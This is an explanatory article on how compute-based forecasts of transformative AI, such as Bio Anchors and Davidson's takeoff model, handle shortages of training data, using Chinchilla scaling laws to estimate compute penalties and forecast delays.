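# How compute-based AI forecasts treat limits on training data

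## What does it mean to count a data shortage as extra compute?

Developers train a large AI model by running a very large amount of text, images or other data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that data well. The two main inputs are computing power and data. Several well-known forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did, are based on computing power. Forecasters estimate how much computing power a transformative system would need, project how fast the supply will grow, and find the year when the supply will be large enough.

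Data doesn't fit neatly into compute-based forecasts. A forecaster who expects developers to run short of data can raise the estimate of how much compute they will need, on the assumption that extra compute can make up for the missing data. Or the forecaster can model the supply of data separately, in which case a shortage may delay progress however many chips the world produces. Knowing how compute and data work together in training helps explain the difference between these approaches.

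### Tokens, operations and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers count data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is usually taken to be about three quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens.

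A short formula links the two quantities. When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The same budget could have paid for a model four times as large that saw a quarter of the data.

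Better algorithms get the same performance out of fewer operations, and forecasters often count that improvement as extra compute. Tom Davidson, in a report on AI takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines the effective compute of the largest training run as software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. If one operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, which is much of the measure's appeal.

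### The Chinchilla law

In 2020, few people had reason to include data in compute forecasts. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the ideal amount of data grows only as compute to the power 0.27, so a hundred times more compute requires only about 3.5 times more data. Developers focused on making models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

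Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They also matched the training schedule to the length of each run, which the earlier work had not done. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

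L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. B/D^β is the extra error from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

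Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the constants first published were wrong because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22%. Because the two rates are so close, the way to lower the loss with the least compute is to increase parameters and tokens together.

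Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute, so comparing them shows the benefit of balancing model size and data. In the corrected formula, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13. Chinchilla's terms are both 0.08, and its total loss is lower, at 1.97 against 2.00. Despite this small difference in loss, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6% for Chinchilla and 60.0% for Gopher on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

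When fresh data is unlimited, the compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for a given budget, is about 20 tokens per parameter. This figure is a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a general account of the field, describes it as an empirical calibration based on real training runs. The best ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which higher-quality data lowered it.

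Even as a rule of thumb, the scaling rule from Hoffmann and colleagues raised expectations of how much data large models would need and made it possible to put a number on the data limit. If model size and data grow in step, each grows as roughly the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the tokens, compared with 3.5 times under the older advice. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters 216 trillion, which they called "far beyond what is currently used to train large models".

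Every run used to fit the Chinchilla law made less than one full pass over its data, so D measured both how long a model trained and how much distinct text it saw. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for a trillion new tokens as for a hundred billion tokens seen ten times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two quantities in small experiments, with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. Having less data raised the loss more for larger models in these experiments, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts the same increase at every model size.

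### Why developers now use far more data than the rule advises

Developers now generally use far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. In a table kept by the research group Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3-70B has 214 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, has 400 per active parameter. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter, and the smaller model has about 2,500. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 models and found a median of 1,040 among conventional models with one to ten billion parameters. Very large conventional models have stayed closer to 20 tokens per parameter, with Llama 3.1-405B at 39.

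Chinchilla's rule minimises the cost of training, but a developer also pays each time someone uses the model, and pays more when the model is larger. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that developers therefore deliberately train smaller models for longer than the rule advises. When the researchers added the cost of sampling many answers to a question, the best model was even smaller, though they fitted this result to models with under a billion parameters.

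The number of tokens a developer uses is therefore a poor guide to how many it needs. Llama 3-70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have suited a model of about 230 billion parameters trained on fewer than 5 trillion tokens. A developer short of data could move back towards that ratio by training a larger model on fewer tokens, though the model would cost more to run. The amount of data this can save is finite, and *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points to the supply of useful data as the limit on training small models for longer and longer.

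### Quantity, quality and coverage

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ in coverage, duplication and difficulty. A developer with plenty of tokens may therefore still lack the right ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages into three kinds, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means that the developer needs more of the same kind of data. A shortage of quality means that the data shows the skill, but at too low a level. A shortage of coverage means that the data does not show the skill at all. The examples below include a few of Forethought's.

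| What is missing | Text | Video | Office work on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More encyclopedia articles like those already collected | More hours of ordinary street footage | More recordings of routine invoice entry |
| Quality | Expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems, where the collection has mostly students' attempts | A master plumber's repair, where the collection has mostly amateurs' | A senior analyst's spreadsheets, where the collection has mostly beginners' |
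| Coverage | Any account of a craft that nobody has written down | Any footage of workers operating a certain factory machine | The steps by which an analyst builds a financial model, where the collection has only finished models |

The D in the Chinchilla law is the quantity of training data. The law assumes that additional data comes from the same pool, and it predicts the average loss on text like the text in that pool. Better data would change the fitted constants. If the pool lacks a skill, the loss might not reveal the gap at all, because a test set drawn from the same pool lacks the skill too. A measured exchange rate between compute and data quantity therefore can't simply be applied to office work that nobody has recorded.

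### The two treatments

The compute-penalty treatment expresses a data shortage as extra compute. Suppose a milestone needs an amount R of effective compute when fresh data is plentiful. With less data, developers can train a larger model on what they have, train on it several times, or use compute to produce more, and each option takes extra operations. The first is the simplest: under the Chinchilla law, a larger model (N) can make up for somewhat less data (D). The forecaster estimates the total increase as a factor k, the compute penalty, and the milestone arrives when effective compute reaches k × R. The delay then depends on how fast effective compute grows. In the simplest model in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research, growth averages about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold every two years. At that pace, a penalty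 of ten delays the milestone by two years and a penalty of three by about one.

The separate-constraint treatment gives data its own requirement, supply and growth rate. The milestone arrives only when there is both enough effective compute and enough suitable data. If the compute is ready in 2030 and the data in 2034, the milestone arrives in 2034, and doubling the world's chip production would not bring it forward. Scaling research also gives this treatment some support. In the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model trained on D tokens cannot get its loss below E + B/D^β. Huang and colleagues fitted a law in which the larger of the two error terms dominates, so whichever of model size and data is scarcer limits the run. They used models of 60 to 271 million parameters for the fit and checked it at 778 million.

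Whether a forecaster treats a data shortage as a compute penalty or as a binding constraint determines which news should change the forecast date. If investment in chips doubles, the date moves earlier under a compute penalty but stays the same under a binding data constraint. In the second case, the relevant news is about licensing deals, recordings of people at work, and the building of RL environments, which are task settings with an automatic or graded score where a model learns by trial and error.

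The choice also affects how carefully a forecast needs to treat data. Compute-based forecasts are already very uncertain. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy puts the gap between AI that could readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them at one to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. Multiplying the compute requirement by three or even ten to account for a data shortage makes little difference within that range, so a forecaster could reasonably leave it out. If data is instead treated as a separate resource that grows more slowly than compute, the shortage is harder to absorb into that uncertainty, because the gap between the two widens every year.

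A single penalty factor k describes a shortage of a fixed size, but the compute-optimal amount of data keeps rising with the square root of compute, while Xu and colleagues expect the supply of natural text to grow more slowly than compute does. If so, k has to rise over time. Experiments would have to measure how steeply it rises, which determines whether the two treatments give similar dates or very different ones. A forecast can represent a penalty of a million in the same way as a penalty of three, but if compute grows tenfold every two years, the larger penalty takes twelve years to make up for, and a developer facing it would probably collect the data instead.

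## How do the main forecasting models handle data?

The best-known compute-based forecasts do not model the supply of training data. Some calculate how much data a transformative model would need and others leave data out of their equations, but in both cases the forecast date depends mainly on when developers will have enough effective compute. Most of the forecasters knew that data might slow progress, and they dealt with it in caveats and by adjusting their final probabilities, so the written discussion around these models matters as much as the formulas.

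### Cotra's training formula

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report titled *Forecasting TAI* (transformative AI) *with biological anchors*, known as Bio Anchors. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Nobody could measure how much compute such a model would take, so Cotra (2020) estimated it by comparison with the human brain and its evolution. She focused on compute partly because it has a standard unit and data doesn't, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Compute had also grown much faster than algorithmic efficiency, and many older algorithms had started to work well only once researchers had more compute to run them on.

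Most of the forecast rests on one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size, and Cotra's central estimate is 1,700 × P^0.8. H is the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is about a second or less for predicting the next word, but it could be months for a skill whose results take months to show up.

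Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The model then needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 data points, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. If each data point lasts one subjective second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a little under 10³¹. If each lasts a subjective year, or about 32 million seconds, training on the same number of data points takes about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, the longer horizon would delay the milestone by about 15 years.

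Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three cases. The median requirement is around 10³¹ FLOP for a typical horizon of about half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ for about nine hours, and 10³⁸ for one year. She combined full probability distributions for each quantity, so multiplying the central values doesn't reproduce these medians exactly. Epoch AI lists the weights of the three cases as 15%, 30% and 20%. Another 10% goes to a version that uses the same formula with horizons of a year or more, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Three quarters of the forecast's weight therefore depends on a formula that includes a data requirement.

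Horizons as long as a year come from an argument about data efficiency. Current training methods need far more experience than people do. Cotra mentions that DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft play, while professional players train for a few years. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that researchers probably couldn't write a learning algorithm that good by hand. They would have to train a model to be a good learner, as natural selection had done with animals over generations lasting months or years. Training over such long horizons would take more compute, but the resulting model could then learn from little data.

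The formula also converts assumptions about the mix of training data into a compute requirement. A transformative model would learn some skills from instant feedback and others from feedback that takes years. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The mix's effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, which makes the compute requirement about 150,000 times higher. Cotra had no measurement to show which share was closer to the truth.

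### Where Cotra's data would come from

Cotra's formula gives the amount of data a model needs but doesn't check whether anyone could supply it. If the transformative model learned entirely from text, with the shortest horizon, it would need 6.5 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds of data. A subjective second for a language model is three or four words, so the total comes to about three quadrillion tokens, roughly 90 times what the larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on. This requirement isn't especially high for a model of that size, since it amounts to about ten tokens per parameter, half the ratio in the later Chinchilla rule.

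Cotra's formula leaves out the cost and availability of training data, as one of her own examples shows. She estimated the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The horizon is one hour, the model performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, and it has about three billion parameters. Training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. Those numbers imply 65 billion data points of an hour each, or more than seven million years of play. If the model is to learn how to learn games, rather than memorise a few, the play has to cover a great many different games. The $200 million covers only computation, and Cotra presents the example "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck".

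For the longest horizons, she imagined developers generating the experience in simulation. Many copies of an agent would compete and cooperate in rich worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The simulations would have to run much faster than real time, so people could take part in only a tiny fraction of them. Compute would then produce most of the data, provided that somebody had built worlds varied enough to teach general skills. Building them is a design problem, and the formula doesn't include the cost or time it would take.

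Cotra also listed ways developers might shorten the horizon, some of which need human data. For example, a model can imitate recordings of experts and so learn a long task from feedback on each short step. Moving from a one-year horizon to a one-second horizon cuts the compute requirement by a factor of more than ten million, but the developer then needs human data, which the formula doesn't count. Cotra pointed out that the amount might be modest, because a small model trained on a limited number of human judgements could grade a much larger model's attempts many times over.

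Cotra's model estimates when the necessary compute will be affordable. Its formula doesn't account for the possibility that datasets and environments won't be ready by then. She wrote that to be precise one would have to "adjust this probability downward by some amount" for this, but didn't say by how much. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as 2025, because a few years is little time to build datasets and other infrastructure. For dates as distant as 2075, she expected it to underestimate the chance, because researchers would probably have found a different route. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage with these expectations in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Cotra again said that data and environments might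 cause delays even after compute became affordable.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy took its training requirements from Cotra's distribution and added a model of how AI would speed up research and economic growth as it advanced. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could readily perform almost all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. That estimate includes any assumptions Cotra made about data. The rest of the model leaves data out, and Davidson acknowledges among its limitations that it covers software and compute "but not data/environments".

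Davidson did consider how including data would change takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Takeoff could be slower if data takes a long time to increase and faster if it increases quickly. He suggested that a fuller framework might define a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross either with more compute or with more and better data. He thought rising investment and AI automation would help with data too, but high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years. His idea falls somewhere between a compute penalty and a separate constraint, but he didn't estimate the size of the gap or the rate at which compute could replace data.

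Davidson's model already had the mathematics to handle a scarce input. He assumed that machines and equipment perform a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. He roughly guessed that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise economic output only about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the compute needed to run experiments limits progress in the same way. He could have treated data similarly, though he would have needed to estimate how much a shortage would limit training.

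Davidson's correction was to judge that takeoff would last about 30% longer than in the simulations. This was partly because AI takes time to deploy and displaced workers take time to find other roles, and partly because developing AI involves laborious work such as gathering data. He didn't say how much of the 30% was for data.

A reader who prefers a compute penalty can roughly estimate its effect from the dates Davidson published for different training requirements. In his model, AI could readily automate nearly all cognitive work in 2038 if training takes 10³³ FLOP, in 2044 if it takes 10³⁶, and in 2050 if it takes 10³⁹. The corresponding dates for transformative AI in Bio Anchors are 2043, 2050 and 2062. A tenfold penalty would delay these dates by about two years in Davidson's model and two to four in Bio Anchors. These estimates are approximate because Davidson also widened the gap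 between partial and full automation as he raised the requirement.

Other errors in the forecasts mattered more than a penalty of that size. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch put at 200%. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives an AGI date of 2030.

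Data may have contributed to that error. Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. All the classifiers trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, so the study couldn't measure any gain from better data. An estimate based on language models that trained on different datasets would include such gains as if they came from better algorithms.

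### Models since 2023

Later forecasters have mostly replaced the brain comparison with scaling laws or trends in what AI systems can do. The Direct Approach, published by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, starts from the Chinchilla law. The further a model's loss is above the irreducible part, E, the less text a careful reader needs to tell its writing from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu used this relationship to estimate how much compute would make the difference hard to spot even in a long document. The law includes training data, but the estimate assumes that developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, so it holds only if they can keep finding fresh text.

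GATE, an economic model that Ege Erdil and colleagues released in 2025, is closer to Davidson's model. Effective training compute determines the share of work AI can automate, and investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. GATE has no separate stock of data for investors to build up.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from the same year, centres on a fictional company that generates large amounts of synthetic data and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. The accompanying timelines forecast relies largely on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. (This differs from Cotra's H, which concerns feedback during training.) The AI Futures Model, which several of the same forecasters published at the end of 2025, links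 time horizons to effective compute and also accounts for the effect of AI doing coding and research. The model can include better training data only as software progress.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker use a simpler relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They treat the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, with algorithmic progress also depending on compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019, they conclude that if compute growth slows, time horizon growth will slow proportionally.

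| Model | What sets the date | Where data appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (Cotra) | When the required training compute is affordable | In the requirement, through parameter count and horizon length |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Effective compute, with AI speeding up research | Only inside the requirement inherited from Cotra |
| Direct Approach | Compute needed to reach a given loss | In the scaling law, with unlimited fresh text |
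| GATE | Effective compute and investment | No separate variable |
| *AI 2027* | Largely the trend in time horizons | In the story, and implicitly in the trend |
| AI Futures Model | Effective compute and automated research | Implicitly, in software progress |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute and algorithms | Implicitly, in the past trend |

A forecast that extrapolates a trend accounts for data implicitly, whereas a formula built from separate factors can leave it out entirely. AI systems improved between 2019 and 2025 while developers were also collecting more and better data, so the observed trend already includes any contribution from that data. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that data will keep improving at a similar pace relative to compute. The forecast will be too optimistic if developers have used up the easily collected data, but it could be too pessimistic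 if they have only just begun paying for the data they want most.

### The dispute over leaving data out

The fullest argument about this omission was in the comments under Karnofsky's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had criticized Bio Anchors in 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce human-level intelligence at all. Karnofsky answered that having enough compute for a brute-force approach, and decades to develop new ideas and training environments, put a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI would take.

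The commenter greghb, who had worked on tests of language ability, thought data was the weakest part of the report. In *All of greghb's Comments + Replies*, greghb said OpenAI had been lucky with GPT-3 because the world had already produced an enormous amount of text for training a model to predict the next word. That gave developers an obvious way to use more compute. If text prediction stopped working before it reached general intelligence, they might have plenty of chips and nothing suitable to train on. A forecaster would then need to know which datasets or environments could teach the missing abilities, and greghb didn't think anybody knew that.

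Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, disagreed. He argued that money can usually buy data, and that it needs to do so for only one transformative task. A company spending $10 billion on compute for a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build environments and collect data. He added that most people whose judgement he trusted saw compute as the main bottleneck, and that humans show that general intelligence is possible without much data. Cotra had also already assigned a 10% probability to the possibility that no realistic amount of compute would be enough with the ideas available in 2020. Kokotajlo read about half of that as covering data and environments, and invited anyone who was more worried to raise the 10% to 25%.

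greghb replied that the familiar examples of bought data, such as pairs of translated sentences, are familiar because they are easy to make. Data that contains the structure of a hard task is another matter, and researchers may be unable to tell whether they have it. Physics textbooks often print the answers to exercises at the back, so a model that had learned physics would predict those pages slightly better. But nobody knew whether the available text was enough to teach a model physics, or had a good way to check. Later language models did learn to solve such exercises, which counts against the pessimistic reading of this example, although developers had by then also begun training them on problems with checkable answers. On the comparison with people, greghb argued that an infant's brain is already the product of a long evolutionary process, whereas Bio Anchors assumes a neural network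 that starts without any of that preparation.

Kokotajlo agreed that modelling data explicitly would be a worthwhile extension, though he still didn't think the problem was especially hard. Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the specific disagreements and called the point "one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors", but he kept his overall estimates. If data became the main obstacle, he expected developers to concentrate on it, and he thought several decades was a long time to work on a problem with so much interest in solving it. The internet would keep growing, and companies could record their researchers at work or design products that collect data. They could also have AI systems compete with each other in simulated environments, which he expected to use a lot of compute.

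In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded that the framework "acts as if" compute were the only major obstacle, but valued it as a way to set rough limits on the date. He put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, because he expected compute to be abundant by then and researchers to have had 40 or 80 years to deal with the other obstacles. He was much more cautious about 2036, partly because 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments.

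That defence has become weaker as the forecast dates have moved closer. Forty years may well be enough to build the missing datasets, but the corrected version of Davidson's model gives a date of 2030, only a few years after the correction. The same faster growth has brought far more money into AI, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But a forecaster with an early date still has to assume that developers will solve the data problem quickly, while Karnofsky could assume that they would solve it eventually.

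### Whether these treatments amount to the same thing

In a later discussion of Davidson's model, one participant suggested that once AI sped up research, training data would grow more slowly than research effort and hold back progress. Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, defended compute as "the currency by which we measure the other inputs". He accepted that a data bottleneck would delay AGI, but expected AI systems close to AGI to produce and check their own training material, much as mathematicians learn from each other's proofs. He also expected algorithms to need less data over time.

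Forecasters can handle a data shortage with a larger compute requirement, a probability weight or no adjustment at all. These methods give different forecasts, so one can't simply be translated into another. In Epoch AI's summary, the Bio Anchors probability of transformative AI is about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Raising the weight on "no amount of compute is enough" from 10% to 25%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, lowers these to about 39% and 65% and caps the probability at 75%, however much compute developers have. A tenfold larger compute requirement instead moves the whole curve two to four years later, which lowers the probability noticeably in decades when it is rising quickly but has little effect by 2100.

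Cotra expected missing datasets to matter most in the near term and less as developers had time to build them, and neither version reflects this. Suppose that suitable data for long office tasks becomes available in 2040. The chance of automating those tasks should be very low before 2040, even if compute is cheap, and the shortage should no longer lower it after that. A permanent probability weight makes the forecast too pessimistic for the later years. A fixed compute penalty can reproduce the 2040 date if the forecaster picks the right number, but the forecast date would still change if chip production did.

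Leaving data out of a forecast amounts to setting the penalty to one and the weight to zero, unless the forecast extends a past trend that already includes improvements in data. This may be reasonable if Kokotajlo's argument about money is convincing. In his example, data adds 10% to the cost of the training run. Spending that money on compute instead would gain developers only about a month if compute grows tenfold every two years. But the 2,000 professionals in the example work for five years, so a developer who hires them only when the compute becomes affordable will still have to wait years for the data.

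## When can extra compute replace missing data?

Under the Chinchilla law, a developer who runs short of data can often reach the same loss by training a larger model. Training on half the usual amount of data takes about a quarter more compute, and training on a quarter of the usual amount takes about four times the usual compute. With less than about a seventh of the usual data, no model is large enough to reach the same loss. Whether a forecast can treat missing data as a need for extra compute therefore depends on how large the shortage will be and how fast it will grow.

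### The cost of a larger model

Suppose a developer starts at the compute-optimal point and has more fresh data available. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the lowest predicted loss for a budget the size of Chinchilla's (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) comes from training a model with 73 billion parameters on 1.34 trillion tokens. The size term of the loss, A/N^α, is then 0.080, and the data term, B/D^β, is 0.076. Their sum, 0.157 before the terms are rounded, is the most that adding parameters and data could reduce the loss.

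Suppose the developer has only a quarter of those tokens. The data term rises by a factor of 4^0.366, or 1.66, to 0.127. To keep the total at 0.157, the size term has to fall to 0.030. The size term shrinks slowly as the model grows, so the model has to be 17 times larger. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so training 17 times the parameters on a quarter of the tokens takes 4.3 times the compute.

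The same steps give a general formula. At the compute-optimal point, shifting a little compute between model size and data leaves the loss unchanged, which means that the size term is β/α times the data term. Let s be the shortage, the compute-optimal amount of data divided by the amount available. The compute penalty k is then

k = (1/s) × [1 − (α/β) × (s^β − 1)]^(−1/α)

The size term must fall to the fraction of its original value given by the expression in square brackets. A, B and E cancel out, so the penalty for a given shortage depends only on the two exponents. A fourfold shortage therefore carries the same penalty for a small model as for a very large one. Besiroglu and colleagues give each exponent a standard error of 0.02, and the range in the table shows how much the penalty changes if either or both are off by that much.

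| Shortage (s) | Model must grow by | Compute penalty (k) | Range of k | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5× | 1.26 | 1.24–1.28 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 6.2× | 2.1 | 1.9–2.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 17× | 4.3 | 3.6–5.3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 62× | 12 | 8–21 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 450× | 75 | 28–570 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 240,000× | 35,000 | 220 to no solution | 0.00001 |
| 7.13 or more | no solution | no solution | limit between 6.4 and 8.0 | – |

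The penalty becomes infinite because a larger model reduces only the size term, not the data term. In the example, the data term alone reaches 0.157 when the data falls to about 190 billion tokens. At that point, even an infinitely large model would only match the original run, and with less data it would do worse.

The penalty also leaves out the extra compute needed to run a larger model. At a fourfold shortage of data, running the model would take roughly 17 times as much compute per token.

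The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) does a similar calculation from the other direction, holding the data at 300 trillion tokens while the model keeps growing. This can match up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary compute-optimal scaling, but it requires increasing compute by two to three orders of magnitude. The paper estimates that this could sustain three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau. With the same constants, the most that growing the model alone can match is exactly a 56-fold increase in compute under ordinary scaling. Matching the first tenfold increase takes 22 times as much compute, and matching a thirtyfold increase takes about 530 times as much.

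### When a forecast can fold data into compute

A forecaster can treat a data shortage as a need for more compute if the penalty, meaning the factor by which compute must increase to make up for the missing data, is finite, known and stable over the forecast period. For shortages of up to about threefold, the penalty is clearly finite and known. It is close to two, and the uncertainty in the exponents barely changes it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the penalty delays a milestone by less than six months.

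At a sixfold data shortage, the compute penalty is still finite but too uncertain to use. An error of 0.02 in the exponents can put it at 28 or at 570, and those two values give forecast dates almost two years apart. Treating a data shortage as a compute penalty therefore stops being useful some way before the penalty becomes infinite.

The penalty is harder to keep stable. Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets used to train large language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and estimated that the amount of text on the web grows by 0 to 10% a year. If both trends continued after developers had used all the suitable text, the shortage would more than double every year and reach the sevenfold limit in about two and a half years. A forecaster who chose a penalty at the start would need a very different one by the end.

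Folding data limits into the compute estimate also fails when more compute wouldn't make the data arrive sooner. For example, recording people's work on year-long projects takes at least a year, so the forecast needs a separate estimate of when that data will be available.

When data is for sale, money is a better common unit than compute. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between buying data and paying for training. Their method gives the ordinary Chinchilla split when data is free, and smaller datasets with more passes over them as the price of data rises. It supports Kokotajlo's argument that companies can usually buy the data they need, as long as someone is selling enough of it.

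### A stylised forecast

An example shows how much this can change a forecast. Suppose a milestone takes 1,000 times today's training compute when data is plentiful, compute grows fivefold a year, and algorithms stay the same. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year, so fivefold is the top of that range. With no data shortage, the milestone arrives in 4.3 years.

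Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the compute-optimal amount of data grows as compute to the power 0.487, so reaching the milestone takes 29 times today's data. Suppose also that today's largest run is compute-optimal, and that the supply of usable data stops growing at a fixed multiple of what that run used.

| Usable data, relative to today's run | Shortage at the milestone | Compute penalty | Delay | Milestone arrives in |
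|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29× or more | none | 1 | none | 4.3 years |
| 7.5× | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 5× | 5.8 | 47 | 2.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 4× | 7.2 | no solution | unbounded | never |

Lowering the data limit from 7.5 to 5 times today's data delays the milestone by about another year and a half. Lowering it from 5 to 4 times makes the milestone unreachable, and estimates of the stock of usable data could easily be off by that much. A forecaster who is unsure which row is right can't summarize the uncertainty as an average delay, because one of the delays is infinite.

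The last row also assumes that the data supply doesn't grow at all. If usable data starts at four times today's amount and grows by 10% a year, the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range for web text, the delay is about 1.1 years. At 2% a year, it is about three years. Whether the milestone has a date at all therefore depends on a growth rate that looks negligible beside that of compute, which is a good reason to give data its own growth rate in the model.

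The results also depend on the fitted constants. The 2022 constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, produced by a flawed fitting procedure, give a delay of 1.6 years with 7.5 times today's data and no solution in the other two cases. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis fitted the same formula to single-pass runs of models with 14 to 600 million parameters and found α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. With those exponents, the three delays shrink to about two, five and nine months.

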